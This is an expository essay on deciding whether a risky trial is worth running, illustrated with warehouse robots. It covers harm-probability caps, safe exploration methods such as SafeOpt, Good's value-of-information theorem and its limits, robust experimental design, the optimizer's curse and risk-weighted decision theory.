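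Two of Nordhaus's points are useful for someone considering a trial, whoever is right about the climate. The first is that the tail matters only where the decision can change it. If an earthquake could destroy the warehouse whichever lift the robots use, that risk cancels out of the comparison. The second is a way to check whether the tail determines the answer, which he illustrates with rules for building near a fault line. An analyst first plans for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeats the calculation with limits of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The calculation is usable if the recommended distance from the fault stops changing much, but if the distance keeps growing, the answer depends on the limit at which the analyst stopped.

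### Caps on the probability of harm

An operator who can't reach a stable answer can set a cap on the probability of disaster and reject any trial that exceeds it before counting the benefits. The operator then has to estimate how likely a disaster is, but not how bad the worst one could be. Moldovan and Abbeel set such a cap with δ, the minimum probability of being able to get home. A δ of 0.999 allows a one in 1,000 chance of never getting home.

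A cap can also reject trials that the survival condition would accept. If a trial's information were worth $2 million, the condition would allow a nearly 50% chance of destroying a $2 million business. An owner might accept that gamble with his own money, but the operator's profits can't override the claims of workers who could die in the fire. The Nuremberg Code limits experiments in a similar way.

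The cap on risk has to cover the whole series of trials. If the operator allowed a 0.5% risk of disaster in each of 200 trials, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

For smaller harms, the operator can limit the average harm instead. Suppose a contract lets the operator crush three boxes in 100, and the old lift crushes two. Even if the new lift crushed every box, the operator could try it on about one box in 98 and stay within the limit on average. Liaw and Plaut note that many methods with a safe fallback depend on this kind of slack. Those methods also assume a known limit to the damage from each attempt, which holds for a crushed box but not for a fire that can spread.

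Applying any cap still requires an estimate of the probability of irreversible harm. To show that a trial is below a cap of one in 1,000, the operator needs either about 3,000 trials without such harm or a model that it trusts. If the model leaves out battery fires, the trial could meet the cap however likely a fire is.

### Starting from what is already safe

The operator can also use the result of each safe trial to decide how far the next one may go. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for settings such as the speed of a lift. Suppose a lift at 1 metre per second puts a joint under 60% of its breaking load, and the operator wants to stay below 90%. The engineer is sure that the load rises by at most ten percentage points for every extra 0.1 metres per second, so the operator can treat speeds up to 1.3 as safe without testing them. If a test at 1.3 then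 measures a load of 72%, the operator can treat speeds up to 1.48 as safe.

SafeOpt replaces these exact figures with a Gaussian process, which allows for noisy measurements. It tries only settings that are very probably safe, and concentrates on those that might be the best or might extend the safe range.

When actions move the agent, it must also be able to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the approach to such problems when the environment has a finite number of states and there is no randomness in where an action leads. The sampled models that Vignola and colleagues used in 2026 serve a similar purpose for robots with more complicated movements.

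These methods need a measurement that gives warning before the harm occurs. The load on a joint rises gradually, but a battery may look normal until the lift that tears it open. The methods also can't reach safe settings that lie beyond dangerous ones. If speeds between 1.6 and 1.8 shook the arm to pieces and a speed of 2 was safe and better, the operator would never discover the better speed.

### Making the trial smaller

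The operator can often limit the damage a disaster would do instead of estimating its probability more precisely. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter. He lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and tries the controls while it is still low enough to land safely if he switches it off. In the warehouse, the operator could test one robot behind a fireproof wall. A battery fire would then cost $50,000, and the operator would still be in business to use what it had learned.

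Suppose this smaller trial would remove only half of the remaining uncertainty, making it worth $11,300 to the undecided operator. If it also costs $6,000, it is worth running as long as the risk of fire is below about 10%, whereas the limit for the trial that could burn down the warehouse was 0.5%. The operator no longer needs hundreds of trials without a fire, or a precise model, to know that the risk is within the limit.

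A small trial can miss harms that appear only at a larger scale or after longer use. Testing one robot behind a wall can't show whether it would collide with forty others, and a week of lifting won't show what happens to a joint after three years. The operator can still expand in stages, keeping each small enough that it could recover from any harm, but the last stage will always be larger than anything it has tried.

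### The people harmed by caution

A cap on a trial's risk can leave a larger risk in place. Suppose an old lift has a 2% chance each year of seriously injuring a worker, and the operator will use it for ten more years unless a trial supports replacing it. A new lift has an even chance of removing the danger completely, and a conclusive trial of it has a 0.5% chance of causing one such injury. A cap of 0.1% would forbid the trial. This would prevent 0.005 expected injuries during the trial but allow 0.1 that the trial could have averted, twenty times as many.

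The operator could avoid this by comparing the trial's risk with the risk of the baseline action, not with zero. This is hard because a worker injured in a trial has an obvious complaint against whoever ordered it, while an injury from the old lift looks like a normal part of doing business. The trial may also put different workers at risk, and they have to agree to take that risk.

In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing coronavirus vaccines by deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers, which would need far fewer people than an ordinary trial. The main objection was that the infection could kill a volunteer and had no reliable cure. British researchers gave the virus to 36 volunteers in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Eighteen became infected, and none became seriously ill.

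Eighteen infections without serious illness show only that the risk of serious illness was probably below about 15%. Records of the many young adults who had already caught the virus were cheaper and gave better evidence that the risk was low, but few such records existed when Eyal and colleagues made their proposal. It is still unclear whether an earlier study would have saved lives, because infections were so common in 2020 that the ordinary vaccine trials produced results within months.

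## When the calculation itself is unreliable

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence that costs nothing never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if some result might change the choice. The necessity test uses the same reasoning, so it depends on the same assumptions. When one of them fails, the calculated value of a trial can be too high or too low.

### Good's proof and what it assumes

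Write p(z) for the probability of result z. An operator that chooses now has to pick one action for every result. An operator that waits can pick a different action for each result, and for each one the best action is at least as good as the action it would have picked now. The same must be true on average:

Σ over z of p(z) × max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | z ] ≥ max over a of Σ over z of p(z) × E[ U(a, θ) | z ]

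The left side is the expected utility with the evidence and the right side is the expected utility without it. The difference is the EVSI.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- The operator has a single coherent set of probabilities and judges actions by their expected utility.
- It will update those probabilities correctly and then take the action that looks best.
- The evidence costs nothing.
- Gathering the evidence doesn't affect how well any action turns out.

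Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extended Good's theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred reading that makes one possibility more likely without proving it. But the theorem's other limits remain, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

The necessity test already subtracts the cost of a trial, but the trial's effect on the world is easier to miss. Suppose the new lift is equally likely to save $40,000 or lose $10,000, and its grippers cost $10,000. If the operator buys now, it gains $5,000 on average. A free and perfectly accurate trial looks like an improvement. But if the supplier hears that the trial went well and raises the grippers' price to $38,000, the operator gains only $2,000 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, when it doesn't buy, so its average gain falls to $1,000.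 The operator can correct the calculation by including the price rise.

The other two assumptions are harder to check. Even when both hold, the theorem shows only that the operator will expect to benefit, according to its own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, free evidence can make the operator's decisions worse.

### A wrong model used twice

An experimenter who maximises expected information gain uses the same model to predict the results of each design and to interpret the actual results. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* explains that if the model is wrong, some designs will look very informative but yield little information when run.

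Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, test a simple case. The true response to a setting x between −4 and 4 is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus some noise, but the experimenter assumes a straight line. If the response were a straight line, it would be best to measure at the two ends, because noise in the readings would tilt the fitted line least. With enough readings to average out the noise, the experimenter finds a response of −15 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 4. A line fits both perfectly, so the experimenter sees no sign of a problem. In the middle, however, the line predicts −7 when the true response is 1. The average squared error over the whole range is 34, compared with 5.7 for a line fitted to readings spread evenly over the range.

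They divide the error of a fitted model into three parts:

error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (fitted − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (fitted − best)

Here "best" means the most accurate prediction that the assumed type of model allows. No amount of data can reduce the first part. The second part tends to be smaller when the experimenter takes readings in the kinds of situation where the model will be used. The third part is negative when the two errors tend to cancel. The paper's method, R-IDeA, multiplies each design's expected information gain by two scores, one for how representative the design is and one for how likely it is to make the errors cancel.

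Over 20 runs with ten readings each, the standard method did worse than choosing readings at random, and R-IDeA did best. But R-IDeA's lead can't have come from the third part of the error, which is always zero for a straight-line model. R-IDeA also did best in two other tests, locating sources of a signal and timing blood samples. Its performance depended on the settings, though, and with some it did worse than random choice in the blood-sampling test. It also requires the experimenter to know where the model will be used.

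A second remedy changes how the experimenter learns from results. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace Bayes' rule with

new belief ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss)

where ω controls how much influence the data have. The loss measures how badly a possible truth fits the data, and they can choose one that gives little weight to readings far from the model's predictions. The same loss also determines how much each possible result counts when the experimenter compares designs.

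They tried this on four problems. In one, the experimenter takes a single blood sample from each of five patients to learn how a drug's concentration changes over a day. The table shows the discrepancy between the predicted and true distributions of readings, averaged over 100 runs (lower is better).

| Method | Model correct | Half the readings corrupted | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design and updating | 0.111 | 0.516 | 0.237 |
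| Standard design, robust updating | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.240 |
| Robust design and updating | 0.348 | 0.367 | 0.204 |
| R-IDeA | 0.112 | 1.352 | 0.495 |

Robustness tripled the discrepancy when the model was correct. It helped when readings were corrupted, mostly through robust updating and only a little through the choice of sampling times. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. By root mean squared error, R-IDeA was best with corrupted readings, at 1.53, followed by the standard method at 1.92 and the fully robust one at 3.03. Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the measure in the table because it compares whole distributions.

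They also chose a low ω for this problem because they knew that half the readings would be corrupted. An operator planning a real trial wouldn't know that. The operator might also want to pay attention to surprising readings, because a battery tearing once in 50 lifts would look like an outlier.

The maximin method treats the choice of design as a game. An imaginary opponent can replace the experimenter's model with any other model within a chosen distance, and picks the one that makes the design least informative. The experimenter picks the design that does best against this opponent. The best way to update is then

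new belief ∝ prior × (likelihood)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and lower values make the experimenter learn more cautiously.

In one test, the experimenter split 100 people between two versions of something to estimate each one's success rate. The real results varied more than the model assumed. Lowering α reduced the typical error from 0.106 to 0.071. Part of this improvement came from cautious updating, which also reduced the error of randomly chosen designs from 0.109 to 0.090. But the design with the smallest error gave all 100 people the same version, which may be a poor way to choose between the two. On a straight-line problem, the best design's error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

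The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and nobody has a reliable way to adjust it as data arrive. As α approaches zero, the value of every design also approaches zero, so an experimenter with too little trust in the model would conclude that no trial is worth running.

### Learning that lowers output

In 2018, the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed how a fixed mistake about one thing can distort what someone learns about another. Their main example is an overconfident person who blames disappointing results on circumstances, adjusts to those imagined circumstances and gets even worse results.

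The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the number of boxes the robots move in an hour is

10 × gripper quality + 10 × sturdiness of the boxes − 2 × (speed − sturdiness)²

with each quantity on a ten-point scale. The best speed is therefore equal to the sturdiness of the boxes. The grippers' true quality is 5, but the operator is certain that it is 6. The boxes' true sturdiness is 6, and the operator starts with the right speed.

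It predicts an output of 120 boxes an hour but moves only 110. Because its assumptions about the grippers are fixed, it attributes the shortfall to weaker boxes and lowers its estimate of their sturdiness to about 5.1. It slows the robots to match, and output falls to 108.5. It treats this drop as further evidence of weak boxes and slows the robots again. Eventually it settles on a speed of 4.6 and an output of 106.2.

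At that point the operator gets exactly the output its model predicts, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake. All the data were free, and the operator followed Bayes' rule at every step. But it would have done better if it had never looked at its output, because it would have kept the right speed.

### Missing possibilities

A trial can also be worth more than its calculated EVSI. Suppose the operator's model covers joint wear and crushed boxes, but the fast lift also shakes the shelves. A week on the floor might reveal this, but the shelves aren't in the model, so the calculated EVSI completely omits this reason to run the trial.

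The operator could use past trials to estimate the value of surprises, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose three of its last 20 trials revealed something important that nobody had thought of, and each discovery was worth $15,000. Surprises would then add about $2,250 to the value of the average trial. With that addition, a trial with a calculated value of $5,000 would be worth more than its $6,000 cost.

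This adjustment should be based on a record of past trials, because otherwise anyone could defend any trial by claiming that it might reveal something unexpected. It should also count only surprises that the cheaper sources would have missed. If the engineer would have mentioned the shelves, that surprise adds nothing to the trial's residual value. Some surprises may be accidents, which count against the trial.

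Even a prior that includes every possibility can make learning look pointless. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and maximises its expected reward. They constructed "dogmatic" priors, which put most of the probability on environments where departing from a particular policy brings no reward ever again. The agent follows that policy as long as it keeps earning a reasonable amount, even if other policies would earn far more.

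Suppose the operator is 99% sure that a single fast lift would burn down its $2 million warehouse. It would expect to lose $1.98 million by trying one, so it keeps using the old method. A million safe lifts with the old method would not change the 99% estimate, because the operator already expected them to be safe. In practice, it could test a battery on a bench and find that the risk is tiny. But Leike and Hutter's prior can penalise every departure from the policy, including the bench test.

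The agent couldn't find the error by checking its calculations, because they are all correct given the prior. The belief might also be true. Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent relies on similar doomsday models to avoid causing disasters, and it has a mentor to try the actions it won't take.

### Choosing the trial that looks best

An operator that picks the trial with the highest estimated value from many candidates will tend to overestimate that trial's value, just as it would overestimate the best of ten policies compared using recorded data. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If ten trials each have a true net value of zero, and the operator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $5,000, the highest estimate will be about $7,700 on average. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one trial will appear worth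 running.

The usual correction is to move every estimate towards what similar trials have been worth. If their true net values averaged −$2,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, the estimate and the past average would deserve equal weight. An estimate of $7,700 would then become $2,850. Less reliable estimates should move further, because a large error is more likely to have put them at the top. (The bias in nested simulation is a separate problem, and can push the estimates up before anyone compares them.)

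*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* measures how much value an experimenter can lose by optimising noisy estimates directly. On a linear problem with ten unknowns, using 16 simulated results per estimate, this method lost an average of 0.327 units of value compared with the best design. A more cautious rule lost only 0.077. It chose designs at random, favouring those with high estimates but with a penalty for moving far from an even spread. Using 256 simulated results per estimate reduced the loss to 0.282 for the direct method and 0.018 for the cautious one. The direct method therefore still lost more with 256 results than the cautious one did with 16.

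Someone who wants a trial to go ahead can create the same bias without saying anything false, by trying ten reasonable sets of assumptions and reporting only the one that gives the highest value. The bias would be smaller than in the example if the ten estimates shared most of their errors, but a reader who saw only the highest one couldn't tell how large the bias was, so the report should include all ten.

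### Reasons to refuse free evidence

Good's first assumption fails for people who don't assign a single probability to each possibility or don't judge actions by expected utility. Some of them would pay to avoid free evidence.

The gambler again has two coins under cups. The first is fair, but the second came from a trick shop, and she has no idea how often it lands heads. The chance that the coins match is still exactly one half, because the fair coin is equally likely to match the second or not, whichever way the second landed. She wins $12 if they match and loses $10 if they don't, so the bet is worth $1 on average.

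Now suppose she can look at the first coin for free. If it shows heads, the coins match only if the second coin is also heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. If it shows tails, she has the same problem. Philosophers call this dilation, because her range of probabilities widens whatever she sees. If she judges bets by their worst case, she will turn this one down after looking. She knows this in advance, so she would pay up to $1 not to look.

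In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld identified cases in which a decision-maker could prefer ignorance, including this kind of worst-case reasoning. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. Its argument depends on how the gambler approaches a series of choices. If she could commit in advance to taking the bet whatever the coin showed, looking wouldn't harm her. One can also blame the worst-case rule, because a gambler who settled on any single probability for the second coin would never pay to avoid looking.

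The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different reason to refuse. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't affect Good's theorem, because the utilities can already make losses count for more than gains. In Buchak's theory, people can also care about how the risk is spread over the possible outcomes. One version starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

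Suppose the new lift is equally likely to gain $4,000 or lose $10,000, and a free test identifies which with 90% accuracy. Someone who maximises expected money would value the test at $1,300. Under Buchak's rule, a favourable result makes the lift worth

−10,000 + 0.9² × 14,000 = $1,340

so the operator would adopt it. But before the test, there is a 5% chance of a misleading result that leads to the loss, a 50% chance of keeping the old lift and a 45% chance of the gain. The plan to test and then act on the result is therefore worth

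−10,000 + 0.95² × 10,000 + 0.45² × 4,000 = −$165

By its own standard, the operator would do better to keep the old lift without testing. Buchak accepts that refusing the evidence can be rational in such cases, while critics see this as a reason to reject the theory. Here too, the problem disappears if the operator can commit in advance to ignoring the test result, but the test is then useless.

A company could end up in the gambler's position if its analysts plan trials using averages but its managers react to results by imagining the worst case. The calculated EVSI will then be based on decisions the managers won't make. The analysts should instead calculate the trial's value from how the managers will respond.

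### Checking the calculation

The simplest check is to change the inputs and see whether the answer changes. With an estimated gain of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000, a conclusive trial is worth $7,900, which is more than its cost of $6,000. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from $30,000 to $50,000, the trial could be worth between $4,500 and $11,500. The trial breaks even at a standard deviation of about $34,500, so the operator should ask what evidence it has that the true value is higher.

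The operator should also repeat the calculation with other plausible models, such as one that allows damage to rise suddenly with speed or one that assumes the simulator's discrepancy is twice as large. If the trial passes under all of them, or fails under all of them, the operator doesn't need to know which is right. If the models disagree, always following the one that gives the worst result would be too strict, as it was for Huang and colleagues' plans, but a cheap measurement may settle which to use. In the straight-line example, a single reading in the middle would have been about 1 where the line predicted −7. The standard method wouldn't choose that reading, because a straight-line model implies that there is more to learn at the ends. So it can be worth taking a few readings where the model predicts that they will be uninformative.

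After the operator picks a trial, someone who had no part in the choice should estimate its value again with fresh data or simulations. The optimizer's curse doesn't inflate this second estimate, but it will still be wrong if it relies on the same faulty model as the first.

Over time, the operator can compare its predictions with what happened. Parsons and Bao's ratio of realised to expected value should average 1, but it varies widely between trials, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 for a trial like the one above. Even after 30 such trials, the average would be uncertain by about 0.75 in either direction, so the operator could easily miss that its trials were worth half what it predicted.

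Checking the predicted results themselves is faster. Before each trial, the operator can write down a range that it is 90% sure will contain the result. If six or more of the next 20 results fall outside their ranges, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because 90% ranges of the right width would miss that often only about 1% of the time.

Neither score shows when the operator has undervalued a trial and skipped it, because the operator sees results only from the trials it runs. It could correct for this by occasionally running a small, safe trial chosen at random from those that failed the necessity test. Part of the trial's purpose would be to check the operator's estimates.

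It makes sense for the operator to replace the calculation with a fixed rule when plausible models disagree and no cheap evidence can distinguish between them, when the only person able to make the estimate wants a particular answer, or when the calculation would cost more than the trial. A cap on the probability of irreversible harm is one such rule.

A fixed rule will sometimes require an unnecessary trial, but the operator can work out the most it could waste. Suppose the rule is to test every new lifting method for a day on one robot behind a fireproof wall. If each test costs $500, including expected harm and delay, and the operator considers ten new methods a year, the rule can waste at most $5,000 a year on average.
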